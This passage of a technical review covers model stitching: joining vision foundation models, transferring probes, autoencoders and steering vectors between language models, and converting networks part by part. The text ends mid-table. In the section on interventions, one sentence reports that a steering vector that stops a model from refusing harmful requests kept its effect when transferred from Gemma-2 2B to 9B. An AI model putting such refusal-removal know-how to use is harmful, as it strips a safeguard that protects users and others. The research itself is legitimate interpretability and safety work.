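|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
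| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, direct matching | 49.4 | 48.2 | 51.0 | 48.5 | 45.3 | 48.2 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, final-feature matching | 51.4 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 51.0 | 55.7 | 54.7 |
| DINOv2 → SigLIP2, both stages | 51.7 | 55.8 | 59.3 | 68.0 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, direct matching | 29.9 | 32.4 | 26.9 | 42.4 | 43.7 | 47.2 |
| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, final-feature matching | 46.4 | 47.1 | 43.3 | 47.3 | 48.8 | 50.8 |
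| SigLIP2 → DINOv2, both stages | 53.8 | 53.8 | 61.9 | 69.6 | 70.4 | 72.2 |

Final-feature matching beat direct matching at every cut. From SigLIP2 to DINOv2, its advantage shrank from 16.5 points at layer 2 to 3.6 at layer 22. This fits the explanation that errors grow through the layers after the cut, since more layers follow an early cut. From DINOv2 to SigLIP2, however, the advantage was only 2 points at layer 2 and peaked at 10.4 points at layer 18, so growing errors can't be the whole explanation in that direction.

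The steep rise with depth comes almost entirely from the second stage. For DINOv2 stitched to SigLIP2, final-feature matching alone gives 51% to 56% at every depth. Adding the task loss raises the score by 0.3 points at layer 2 and by about 17 points at layers 14 and 22. The high scores at deep cuts therefore depend heavily on how much the stitching layer can learn about satellite images, and are a weaker measure of how well the two models fit together.

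### Stitching a model to itself

A stitched model reaches 72.0% accuracy, much higher than either linear probe, but the comparison is unfair because only the stitched model has an extra nonlinear layer trained on satellite images.

As a control, the researchers cut a single model, inserted the same kind of stitching layer at the cut, and trained it with the same recipe. Any gain that comes only from the extra trained layer should also appear in this self-stitched model.

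| Cut after layer | DINOv2 to itself | SigLIP2 to itself | DINOv2 to SigLIP2 | SigLIP2 to DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 41.5 | 50.5 | 55.8 | 53.8 |
| 14 | 59.7 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 69.6 |
| 18 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 72.0 | 70.4 |
| 22 | 69.9 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 72.2 |

Most of the gain also appears when SigLIP2 is stitched to itself. At layer 18, stitching DINOv2 to SigLIP2 scores 18.5 points above SigLIP2's linear probe, and stitching SigLIP2 to itself scores 15.9 points above it. The remaining 2.6 points can be attributed to the second model.

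The self-stitching control is too weak at early cuts. A stitching layer that left the activations unchanged would do as well as the linear probe, but both self-stitched models score below their probes at layer 6, so training evidently failed to find even this simple solution. The probe is therefore the harder baseline at that cut. The join from DINOv2 to SigLIP2 beats SigLIP2's probe by 2.3 points, while the reverse join beats it by only 0.3.

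### Do the models complement each other?

The researchers attribute the remaining gain to "knowledge fusion", in which the stitched model combines complementary strengths of its two halves. They suggest that DINOv2 represents visual structure robustly, while SigLIP2 captures meaning better.

The nonlinear stitching layer might itself account for the improvement, though this is less likely because the self-stitched models had the same kind of layer. With a linear stitching layer at layers 6 and 14, the joins in both directions still beat both self-stitched models, even though those used the more capable MLP. At layers 18 and 22, the linear join from SigLIP2 to DINOv2 also did better, while the reverse join fell just short.

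Training with the task loss is another concern, because Smith and colleagues showed that it can join networks that share very little information. The two-stage accuracies are therefore poor evidence that DINOv2 and SigLIP2 have learned the same features. They are also hard to interpret as evidence of fusion, because the stitching layer has learned the task.

The results of final-feature matching alone are more useful here because the stitching layer is trained without labels. Its target is SigLIP2's own features, so a perfect match would score exactly 53.5%. At layers 10, 18 and 22, the join from DINOv2 scored between 54.7% and 56.1%, and this slight improvement must come from the mismatch. The stitching layer may have kept useful information from DINOv2. It may also have lost details that don't matter for satellite images, which would help a classifier with only 230 examples per category.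 In the opposite direction, the joins never beat SigLIP2's probe.

The researchers also tried a more powerful stitching layer. They reused one of the source's own transformer layers, with a small trainable change to its weights (a method called LoRA), so that the stitching layer could also move information between tokens. It usually did worse than the MLP. They suggest that some mismatch may help, since a stitching layer that reproduced the receiver's activations perfectly would add nothing from the source.

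They also checked individual predictions at layer 22. For the join from SigLIP2 to DINOv2, exactly one of the two self-stitched models was right on 313 test images. The stitched model got 194 of these right, compared with 164 for the better self-stitched model, DINOv2. It also got 47 images right that both self-stitched models got wrong, but this was nearly offset by the 40 it got wrong that both got right. Its gain therefore came mostly from images that only one self-stitched model got right.

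The net gain over self-stitched DINOv2 was 37 images. Given how many images the two models differ on, chance would typically produce a difference of about 17, so this result alone is suggestive but not conclusive. Results on other data make it more convincing. At layer 22, the better of the two joins beat the better self-stitched model by 1.6 points on 106 species of moths and butterflies and by 1.2 points on 102 types of aircraft. There was also a half-point gain on ADE20K, where the task is to label every pixel of a scene.

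The researchers report 40 joins among all four models, covering five pairings in both directions at four depths. On fMoW, 31 of these beat both corresponding self-stitched models. Five of the eight clear failures had CLIP as the source. With a cut at layer 22, for example, CLIP feeding DINOv2 scored 64.0%, while DINOv2 stitched to itself scored 69.9%. The researchers argue that CLIP, which is weaker on these images, discards information that a stronger receiver cannot recover.

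CLIP did very well as a receiver, however. The highest score, 73.2%, came from feeding the output of SigLIP2's first 18 layers into CLIP's last six. SigLIP2's features worked better with the later layers of this weaker model than with SigLIP2's own, which had reached 69.4%. CLIP may have learned something that SigLIP2 did not. Alternatively, joining any two different networks may help a little, because the stitching layer then has to translate the activations instead of leaving them almost unchanged. Stitching together two training runs of the same model would help separate these explanations. If they gained as much, complementary training data could not be the reason.

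### Early layers in small and large networks

Early layers are the hardest to join in the foundation models, although they were usually the easiest in the small classifiers. Bansal and colleagues, for example, could use the first half of a source classifier's layers with little loss of accuracy even when half of its training labels had been random.

The features themselves may explain part of the difference. Two networks trained on the same small photographs probably have similar detectors for edges and colours in their early layers, while DINOv2 and SigLIP2 differ in patch size, image resolution, data and objective. Results with the linear stitching layer give this some support. At layer 2 from DINOv2 to SigLIP2, it reached only 26.1% with the two-stage recipe, compared with 51.7% for the MLP. From layer 6 on, the two were never more than 4 points apart.

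But the linear layer reached 50.3% at layer 2 in the opposite direction, so early features are not always incompatible. The self-stitched models also performed poorly at layer 6, even though a model's early features are compatible with its own later layers. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from training a map below so many frozen layers with only 14,260 images. Bansal and colleagues had far fewer layers above the cut in their standard ResNet-18, and they could train the stitching layer on the receiver's own training images. A low score at an early cut is weak evidence that the features differ unless a self-stitched model scores well at the same cut.

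### Building networks from trained parts

In *Deep Model Reassembly*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had already used stitching to build useful networks from parts of 30 trained vision models. They divided each model into four blocks, grouped the blocks by the similarity of their inputs and outputs, measured with CKA, and built new networks by taking one block from each group. The best network reached 78.6% accuracy on ImageNet with all blocks frozen and only the stitching layers and final classifier trained. Training the whole network raised this to 83.2%. Smaller networks depended much more on retraining. The smallest reached 41.2% with frozen blocks and 76.9% after training all its weights for the same number of passes through the data, so much of its accuracy came from adapting the parts to each other.

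*Stitchable Neural Networks* (Pan, Cai and Zhuang, 2023) joined three sizes of one vision transformer, DeiT, to get 71 networks that share their weights. A device can switch between them depending on how much computing power is available. One network, made of six layers from the medium model and six from the large one, reached 81.5% accuracy on ImageNet with about a third less computation than the large model, which reached 81.9%. The stitching layers started from the least-squares solution, but training them alone worked well for only some of the networks, so Pan and colleagues trained all the weights. *KLAS* (Sanyal, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) continues this work by using similarity to improve the trade-off between accuracy and computation.

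Pan and colleagues advised against joining models pretrained on different kinds of data, because they expected the representations to be too different for a simple stitching layer. The foundation-model results suggest that their advice was too cautious, at least with a nonlinear stitching layer and final-feature matching.

The foundation-model researchers propose an application called the VFM Stitch Tree (VFM stands for vision foundation model). Some language models that accept pictures use several vision models at once, and each one has to run in full. In a stitch tree, the vision models share one set of early layers, then branch into their own later layers. Stitching layers translate the shared activations where needed.

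The researchers tried this with CLIP and DINOv2 feeding Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters. These systems usually take the vision features from layer 23. If the two vision models share their first 22 layers, the second adds one layer to the first model's 23, or 4.3%. If they share 14, it adds nine, or 39%. With four vision models, sharing 14 layers would reduce the total from 92 layers to 50. These figures leave out the stitching layers, which matter most for the 4.3% figure because it counts only one added transformer layer.

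To measure the benefit, the researchers calculated how much of the improvement from running both models in full the tree preserves:

(score of the tree − score with CLIP alone) / (score with both models − score with CLIP alone)

Averaged over five scores from two tests of answering questions about pictures, the tree that shares 22 layers preserved 45% of the improvement and the one that shares 14 preserved 84%. The results for the tree that shares 22 layers varied widely between the tests. It preserved 38%, 16% and 12% of the improvement on the three scores from VQAv2, a large set of questions about photographs, and 79% and 83% on the two from MME, a test of perception and reasoning.

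A change of a few tenths of a point also moves the percentages a lot, because adding all of DINOv2 raised the VQAv2 scores by only 1 to 3 points. On MME's perception score, the tree sharing 14 layers scored higher than the two complete models, with 134% of their improvement. The comparison also lacks an equivalent of the self-stitch control, such as a tree whose second branch is another copy of CLIP's own later layers. Without one, it is unclear how much of the 45% comes from DINOv2's single remaining layer and how much from giving the language model a second, separately trained view of CLIP's features.

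## Moving features from one language model to another

Stitching can also move a single feature, rather than a whole set of activations, from one network to another. Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in a language model's activation space, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. For example, activations for French text may lie further along one direction than activations for English text. If two models represent French this way, a map between their activations should turn one model's French direction into the other's. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, tested this on small and large models from the same family.

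### Maps between two residual streams

They cut each model at its residual stream, the running sum that its components read and add to. The larger model has longer activation vectors, so they trained one affine map in each direction. With activations written as rows, S for the small model and L for the large one, the maps are

up(h_S) = h_S P↑ + b↑

down(h_L) = h_L P↓ + b↓

Both maps train together on web pages. The loss for each token is

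‖up(h_S) − h_L‖² + ‖down(h_L) − h_S‖² + α‖down(up(h_S)) − h_S‖² + α‖up(down(h_L)) − h_L‖²

with each squared error averaged over the entries of the vector. The first two terms are direct matching, once in each direction. The other two penalise any change to the activations after a round trip, and Chen and colleagues set α to 1. Direct matching alone would have the least-squares solution from the section on image classifiers, but the round-trip terms multiply the two maps together, so they used gradient descent.

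The researchers tested the maps by stitching each pair of models together in both directions. The table gives the loss on web text, which is the average negative log probability a model assigns to the correct next token.

| Pair | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
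| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe these losses as close to those of the intact models and count them as evidence for weak universality, the view that good models share many features but not all. That description fits GPT-2 better than the other two. When the small Gemma model feeds the large one, the loss rises by 0.92, so the correct token gets on average about 40% of the probability it gets in the intact large model. None of the six joins had a lower loss than the small model alone. Some of the increase in loss may come from small errors that grow in the later layers, as in the vision models, so the features may match better than the losses suggest.

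Mapping the small model's activations into the larger model's space and back raised the small model's loss by at most 0.02. This is weak evidence that the models share features. The larger space has more dimensions, so even a random map into it would almost certainly have a map that undoes it.

### Carrying an autoencoder through the maps

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a list of many thousands:

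f(h) = σ(hW_e + b_e)

SAE(h) = f(h)W_d + b_d

Here f(h) has one entry per feature, and σ sets most entries to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest. Each column of the encoder matrix W_e is the direction used to detect one feature, and the corresponding row of the decoder matrix W_d is the direction that feature adds to the reconstruction. Training makes SAE(h) as close to h as possible while keeping few features active.

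Researchers usually train a new autoencoder for every model and layer, which is expensive. Chen and colleagues instead mapped the large model's activations down, applied the small model's autoencoder, and mapped the result back up:

SAE(hP↓ + b↓)P↑ + b↑ = σ(h[P↓W_e] + [b↓W_e + b_e])[W_dP↑] + [b_dP↑ + b↑]

The right-hand side has the form of an ordinary autoencoder for the large model, with the new weights in square brackets. The detecting directions go through the down map, and the decoder directions go through the up map.

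A two-coordinate example shows why detecting and writing directions need different maps. Suppose the up map sends (a₁, a₂) in the small model's stream to (a₁ + a₂, a₂) in the large model's. The down map then sends (b₁, b₂) to (b₁ − b₂, b₂). Take a feature that detects a₁ and also writes to a₁, so that both of its directions are (1, 0) in the small model. In the large model, a₁ equals b₁ − b₂, so the detecting direction becomes (1, −1). The writing direction stays (1, 0), because adding (1, 0) raises a₁ by one without changing a₂. Using (1, 0) as the detector would measure a₁ + a₂ instead of a₁.

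The transferred autoencoders performed much worse than the originals. For Pythia, the transferred autoencoder left 52% of the variance in the large model's activations unexplained, compared with 17% for the original autoencoder on the small model. The corresponding figures were 39% and 11% for GPT-2, and 42% and 21% for Gemma. Replacing the large Pythia model's activations with the reconstruction raised its loss by 2.16.

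Chen and colleagues point out that a transferred autoencoder can read and write only as many dimensions as the small model has. But this limit can't be the main problem in Pythia, because mapping the large model's activations down and back up without the autoencoder raised the loss by only 0.15. The round-trip terms may cause the down map to store details in the small model's space in a form that the small model never uses. The autoencoder, which was trained only on the small model's activations, would then lose them.

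The transferred autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for further training. In Pythia, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than an autoencoder that started from random weights. This saving accounts for the computation used for the maps, about 1% of a full autoencoder run, but not for the small model's autoencoder, which took about two thirds as much computation as the large model's. The method therefore saves computation only if the small autoencoder already exists or someone wants it anyway.

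### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept off a model's activations. Chen and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M, then applied them to Pythia 160M's activations after mapping those into the smaller model's activation space. The probes' average accuracy on eight classification datasets was similar to that of probes trained directly on the larger model. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features also transferred much better than chance, but they did poorly on programming and human languages until the team retrained them.

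A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations to change what the model writes. For each of 20 European languages, Chen and colleagues made a steering vector by subtracting the average activation on English text from the average on text in that language. They multiplied this vector by the map's matrix, leaving out the constant shift, and used the result to steer the other Gemma model. None of the 163 test prompts asked for a particular language, and without steering at most 1% of the answers were in the target language. The table gives the percentage with steering.

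| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Average of all 20 | 54 | 29 | 32 | 22 |

German transferred almost perfectly in both directions, while Czech hardly transferred at all. In the 9B model, the transferred vectors for French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese worked far better than the model's own, which scored only 7% to 9%. It is unclear why the model's own vectors were so weak, but their low scores reduce the average that the transferred vectors have to match.

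Languages that were more common in web text transferred better. The larger model may represent rare languages differently, or the maps' training data, which was mostly English pages, may have included too little Czech for them to learn to map it accurately. The weak results for steering models to follow formatting instructions may have a similar cause. Those steering vectors came from the end of a chat prompt, which contains special formatting tokens that were not in the maps' training text.

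### Grammar transfers more reliably than meaning

To find out which features transfer, Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences with the same grammar and punctuation but unrelated content. They classified features that were active in every version of a sentence as structural (for example, one that responds to the last comma in a list) and all others as semantic (for example, one that responds to food). They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the next-token prediction and correlated these contributions between the two models.

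Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. The researchers suggest that a larger model uses its extra dimensions mostly to represent more specific meanings. But they note that structural features are active more often and account for more of the variance, so minimizing squared error favors maps that preserve them. The division between structural and semantic features is also rough, since a feature that responds only to the word "But" counts as structural.

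A few features kept a more specific role after transfer. Two features in GPT-2 small write mostly to directions that barely affect which token the model predicts, a known sign of features that regulate confidence. They still did this after transfer. Another feature makes an attention head attend more to the start of the text, which effectively switches the head off. In GPT-2 medium, it had the same effect on one head but made another attend less to the start.

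### Anchors, interventions and unpaired text

Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022), in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, avoid training a map at all. They pick a set of anchor examples a₁, …, aₙ and describe each input x by how similar its activations e(x) are to those of the anchors:

r(x) = (cos(e(x), e(a₁)), …, cos(e(x), e(aₙ)))

The cosine depends only on the angle between two vectors, so r(x), like CKA, is unchanged by rotations, reflections and overall changes of scale. Later layers trained on r(x) should therefore also work when r(x) is computed from another network's activations for the same anchors. The two networks' anchors can even be translations of each other. A classifier of English product reviews scored 90.1 (F1, a measure of accuracy out of 100) with its own English encoder, 82.8 with a Spanish one and 65.7 with a Japanese one, without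 any further training. With ordinary activations, the Spanish and Japanese encoders gave 43.7 and 48.7. The later layers have to be trained on relative representations, so the method cannot join two ordinary models that have already finished training. It suits probes better, because they take little compute to train. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that probes for unsafe text did no better than chance when applied directly between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, although the two models have the same width and depth. With anchors, probes from several models transferred well, but on one dataset those from Mistral were weak on most other models.

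Other work from 2025 also used a trained map but concentrated on interventions. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) fitted an affine map from Gemma-2 2B to 9B by direct matching on ten million tokens. They used it to make the larger model mention dogs, write in French or write in capitals. A vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests had about the same effect after transfer as one found in the 9B model itself, though they rated only 15 answers at each steering strength. On multiple-choice tasks, the shifts in preference produced by the transferred vectors correlated closely with those produced by the 9B model's own vectors. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and colleagues, who mainly used a nonlinear map for the same purpose, had mixed or negative results with affine maps.

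Every method described so far needs both models' activations for at least some of the same or corresponding inputs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues removed this requirement in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025). They worked with text embeddings, which are single vectors that each represent a whole text and are mostly used for search. They trained a nonlinear translator on embeddings of one million texts from one model and a million different texts from another. They trained it to produce vectors that a separate network cannot tell from real embeddings, that return to the original when translated back, and that preserve the similarities between texts. Across 20 ordered pairs of models, the correct vector was the closest of 8,192 candidates to the translated one 82% to 100% of the time. This is strong evidence of shared geometry, because the translator was never given matching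 pairs of vectors. It also means that someone who steals a database of embeddings can learn what the original texts were about. But both sets of training texts came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, accuracy fell to 1% for one pair, and training was so unstable that they had to keep the best of several runs.

### Transfer between model families

Chen and colleagues tested only models that share a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) came closest to a replication across model families in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. They fitted affine maps between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, using only the activations at the last token of each text to avoid problems caused by the models' different tokenisers. They trained the maps on neutral Wikipedia sentences, without examples of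 the two concepts to be transferred, truthfulness and positive sentiment.

They transferred probes with the reverse map and steering vectors with the forward map, for the reason shown in the two-coordinate example. They then compared each transferred direction with the receiving model's own. They scaled the steering vectors to change predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that no vector could do better just because it was applied more strongly.

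Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the advantage over chance that the receiving model's own probes had. Transferred steering vectors kept 44% to 93% of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. The models seem to be more alike in how a concept can be detected than in how it can be changed. Sadeghi and Becker treat this as a tendency, because nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by the thresholds they had set in advance. Their original probes were also nearly perfect, which makes losses look small. On a scale that corrects for this, the probes kept 65% to 79% and still did better than the steering vectors in nine comparisons. Some of the loss in steering probably comes from the maps, which explained 13% to 47% of the variance on the concept texts but 48% to 70% on neutral text.

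Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, found a similar gap with a different method. They trained a single list of autoencoder features for four models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each numbered feature is meant to stand for the same thing in all four. The shared autoencoder explained nearly as much variance as separate ones (80% compared with 83%). For all 12 ordered pairs of models, using one model's features to reconstruct the other's activations worked better than the best affine map. Scores for how clearly a written description fitted a feature were closely correlated between models (0.93), but scores for how well changing the feature produced the described effect were much less so (0.37). Training pushes the models to use the same features for the same text, so some of the agreement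 is built in, but it doesn't reward matching effects on the output.

### One direction or the whole state

In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) trained a linear map from the activations of Pythia 160M to those of Pythia 410M. The mapped activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own. However, replacing the larger model's activations with the mapped ones reduced its accuracy on questions that require several steps of reasoning from 8.8% to 0.3%, or to 0.8% after correcting their length. Inserting the model's own activations by the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure itself did not cause the drop.

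Adding a small amount of the mapped activations to the originals, instead of replacing them, gave 9.3%, which is not a reliable improvement. This is unsurprising, because the larger model had already processed the whole question and the smaller one had little to add. The collapse after replacement is more informative. Even with a cosine of 0.97, the mapped activations can contain errors in directions that vary little but still affect the answer.

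Steering tolerates more error than replacing activations, because it keeps the model's own activations and only adds one direction to them. In *VERS* (2026), a steering direction from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters reduced expressions of doubt in Qwen3 models of up to 235 billion. But when a module trained on the small model described larger models' activations in words and rebuilt them from the description, it recovered only 33% to 39% of the variance, compared with 63% in the small model. Successfully transferring a steering vector is therefore good evidence about one feature, but not that two models' activations are interchangeable.

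For that one feature, steering is still a stronger test than the accuracy of a stitched classifier. Smith and colleagues could stitch random noise into an image classifier because the stitching layer had learned the task from labels. The maps between language models are trained on general text without labels for the concept, so they cannot learn it this way. The transferred direction must also produce a specific change in free text through the receiving model's later layers.

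Shared tokenisers and training data could still explain part of the success. The activations at a token partly encode which token it is, so if two models use the same tokens, an affine map can learn to match their activations token by token. A French steering vector, which is partly an average over French tokens, might then transfer even if the models do not share a more abstract feature of French. Chen and colleagues compared their results with random maps and random features, but those comparisons do not rule out this explanation. A better control would be to fit the map to an untrained small model, as Bansal and colleagues did for image classifiers, or to the token embeddings alone.

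The results across families make a shared tokeniser a less likely explanation for why features transfer, particularly for truthfulness, which depends less on individual words than language or sentiment does. Overlapping training data could still explain the results, since Llama, Qwen and Gemma probably all learned from much of the same web text. Bello and colleagues make shared data a condition of their hypothesis. Testing whether it is necessary would require language models trained on separate collections of text, like the image classifiers that Bansal and colleagues trained on separate sets of pictures.

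## Converting a network into another architecture part by part

A replacement module learns its job from a guide network, so it can have a completely different design from the component it replaces. In *Network of Theseus (like the ship)*, Subramaniam, Conwell and colleagues (2025) replace one layer after another to turn a convolutional classifier into one without convolutions, and the language model GPT-2 into one without attention. The name comes from Plutarch's puzzle about whether a ship was still the same ship after the Athenians had replaced its planks one by one. For a network, one can test a version of this puzzle by measuring how much of what the guide learned ends up in the new architecture.

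### Three earlier methods

Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, wanted to train students that were deeper and narrower than their teachers, which plain gradient descent handled badly. They first trained the student's lower layers to predict the teacher's middle layer, by minimising

½‖u(x) − r(v(x))‖²

where u(x) is the teacher's activations, v(x) the student's, and r a small trained map that makes up for the difference in width. They then trained the whole student on the labels and the teacher's output probabilities. On CIFAR-10 a student with about 2.5 million weights reached 91.6%, compared with 90.2% for its teacher, which had about 9 million. When they trained the lower layers on the labels instead, the second stage failed to learn. Matching the teacher's activations had given the student a starting point that the labels could not.

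Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-of-Theseus*, paired every two layers of BERT, a 12-layer language model, with one new layer. At every training step, they chose at random for each pair whether the old layers or the new one would run. The old layers stayed frozen, and the new ones learned from the ordinary task loss, without a matching loss. Because each new layer had to work between old ones, it learned to take in the activations that the old layers produce and to output activations that they can use. The chance of using a new layer rose steadily to 1, after which the new layers trained together on their own. The resulting six-layer model ran 1.94 times as fast as BERT and kept more than 98% of its performance on a set of language tests.

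Subramaniam's group at MIT had also developed a method called guidance, which trains a network on its task while increasing the CKA similarity between each of its layers and the corresponding layer of a frozen guide network. They used it on architectures that usually train badly, such as deep fully connected networks for images. According to MIT CSAIL's *Guided learning lets "untrainable" neural networks realize their potential*, a few steps of matching a guide on random noise, before any real training, were enough to prevent immediate overfitting in such a network. Duitama Cortes (2025), in *GIM*, used guidance only to choose starting weights. The guide in these experiments did not need to be trained, and the same was true in Network of Theseus.

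### One layer at a time

The conversion starts with a frozen guide and a second copy of it, which will become the new network.

1. Replace the first layer of the copy with a new module that has random weights.
2. Run the same batch of 256 inputs through both networks and adjust the new module to make its activations more like those of the guide's first layer.
3. Replace the next layer, and train all the new modules together, each against its own layer of the guide. Repeat until the last layer.
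4. Unfreeze everything and train the whole network on the task, with labels, for 100 passes through the data.

At stage t, with t layers replaced, the loss is

the average over i = 1, …, t of 1 − CKA(Nᵢ, Gᵢ)

where Nᵢ and Gᵢ are the activation matrices of the new network and the guide at layer i. This part needs no labels.

The loss covers only the layers already replaced, so training doesn't take into account how well the remaining original layers further up work with the new activations. They may work poorly, because CKA ignores rotations and shuffled image positions. Subramaniam and colleagues also scale each input's activations to length one before computing CKA, so the score ignores differences in length between inputs as well.

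So a module that matches the guide by CKA may not work in place of the original part. This does little harm during the conversion, because the next layer is also replaced, and its replacement learns to use the new module's output. The final training on the task adapts the remaining original parts, such as the output layer. Subramaniam and colleagues report the accuracy of half-converted networks only after further training on the task.

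Two of the conversions never produce a half-converted network, because they build the new network separately and use the original only to supply targets. The conversion from ResNet-50 to the shallower ResNet-18 builds the ResNet-18 block by block and matches each new block to a group of ResNet-50 blocks. The conversion from GPT-2 Large to GPT-2 Small works the same way, matching each small block to three large ones.

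### Matching neighbours

Subramaniam and colleagues repeated the conversions with a measure based on Huh and colleagues' count of shared nearest neighbours, to check that the results do not depend on CKA. Gradient descent cannot optimise the count itself, because a small change to the weights usually leaves every set of neighbours unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

Differentiable mutual nearest neighbours (D-MNN) replaces the count with weights. If aᵢ is the guide's activation vector for input i, each of its k nearest neighbours j gets the weight

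Pᵢⱼ = exp(−‖aᵢ − aⱼ‖²/τ) / (the sum of the same expression over all k neighbours)

The weights for one input add up to 1, and closer neighbours get more. The new network's activations give weights Qᵢⱼ in the same way. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

the average over inputs i of Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log(Pᵢⱼ/Qᵢⱼ)

Suppose an image has two neighbours, at squared distances 1 and 2 in the guide, and τ is 1. Their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the new network swaps the two distances, its weights are 0.27 and 0.73, and the loss for this image is 0.46. Moving the first neighbour slightly closer lowers the loss, even though the set of neighbours stays the same.

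The temperature τ sets how much the order of the neighbours matters. A large τ makes the weights nearly equal, as in the original score. The paper says this happens when τ is near zero, but that must be a mistake, since a small τ gives all the weight to the single closest neighbour. D-MNN depends only on distances between inputs, so rotating the activations doesn't change it, as with CKA. A good match on either measure therefore doesn't guarantee that the next layer could use the activations.

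### What the conversions achieved

The table gives the results with CKA. It shows ImageNet accuracy for the image networks and perplexity on Wikipedia text for the language models, where lower is better. A perplexity of 50 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in 50. The baseline has the same architecture as the converted network but trains on the task without first matching a guide.

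| Conversion | Guide | Converted | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 → MLP | 69.7% | 62.1% | 33.4% or 40.0% |
| DINOv2 → no attention | 81.0% | 72.6% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50 → ResNet-18 | 76.1% | 73.8% | 68.9% |
| GPT-2 → recurrent network | 37.5 | 50.6 | 121.2 or 119.4 |
| GPT-2 Large → GPT-2 Small | 22.1 | 25.0 | 28.0 |

Two of the baselines have two values because the paper reports different figures in its main results and in its comparison with distillation. The converted MLP gains 22 percentage points even over the higher figure.

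The MLP is the most drastic change. A convolution treats a cat in the left corner like a cat in the right one, while a fully connected layer has to learn this from examples. In the early blocks of ResNet-18, at the usual image size, a layer has about 200,000 inputs and as many outputs, so a full matrix would need 40 billion weights. Subramaniam and colleagues instead used two thin matrices, with 256 to 1,024 numbers in between. Even the thinnest version needs about 100 million weights for one such layer, almost nine times as many as the whole of ResNet-18. The conversion therefore doesn't save memory, but it is interesting because MLPs are notoriously hard to train on ImageNet. The best earlier result that the paper cites is 51.5% accuracy, which Bachmann and colleagues reached with heavy data augmentation. The converted MLP was trained without such augmentation.

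In GPT-2, each attention component gave way to two layers of an Elman network, the simplest kind of recurrent network. It reads the tokens in order and carries everything it remembers in a single vector, which it updates at each token:

hₜ = tanh(Wxₜ + Uhₜ₋₁ + b)

Attention can access any earlier token directly, while an Elman layer must have stored the relevant information in its hidden state h. The converted model is clearly worse than GPT-2 but far better than the baseline. However, the texts were only 128 tokens long, so the recurrent layers did not need long-range recall, which is hardest for them.

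The DINOv2 conversion uses a 12-layer version of the model, smaller than the one in the section on vision models. It replaces each attention component with a small MLP that processes each token separately. The first layer still combines the pixels within each image patch, but no patch can affect another until the last step, which pools all the tokens to make a prediction. Subramaniam and colleagues conclude that communication between tokens is not necessary for classifying images, which seems too strong, since removing it lowers accuracy by 8.5 points. But the baseline already reaches 65.6%, so the task evidently doesn't rely heavily on attention. This fits the attention maps, in which most tokens attended mainly to themselves and their close neighbours. The researchers expect the conversion to fail on tasks such as labelling every pixel. It also reduced the time to process an image only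 modestly, from 0.69 to 0.61 milliseconds on an H100, a data-centre chip, and from 1.03 to 0.87 on a consumer graphics card.

In the GPT-2 Large conversion, blocks of GPT-2 Small with random weights already had a CKA of 0.98 with trained blocks of GPT-2 Large, which left almost nothing to improve. Murphy and colleagues describe this inflation, which occurs here because each text has about 98,000 activations (128 tokens of 768 numbers each) and a batch holds only 256 texts. The result in the table therefore comes from debiased CKA. Its gain of 3 points over the baseline is still uncertain, because the standard errors are 1.5 and 1.0.

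The other conversions kept ordinary CKA because the debiased version gave similar or worse accuracy. Their activations are just as wide, so their very high CKA scores may partly reflect the same inflation. Higher average CKA at the end of the alignment was associated with higher accuracy after task training. But this comparison used successive checkpoints from the last stage of the MLP conversion, and later checkpoints had also been trained for longer.

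D-MNN gave results close to those with CKA. The MLP reached 60.3%, the converted ResNet-18 reached 73.0%, and the recurrent network reached a perplexity of 47.4.

### Why the order matters

Subramaniam and colleagues compared their progressive schedule, in which all the modules inserted so far train together, with three others. The joint schedule replaces every layer at once. The independent schedule trains each module separately on the guide's activations and combines the modules at the end. The sequential schedule inserts modules in order, like the progressive one, but freezes each module before adding the next. These are the results with CKA, each after 100 passes of task training.

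| Conversion | Progressive | Joint | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
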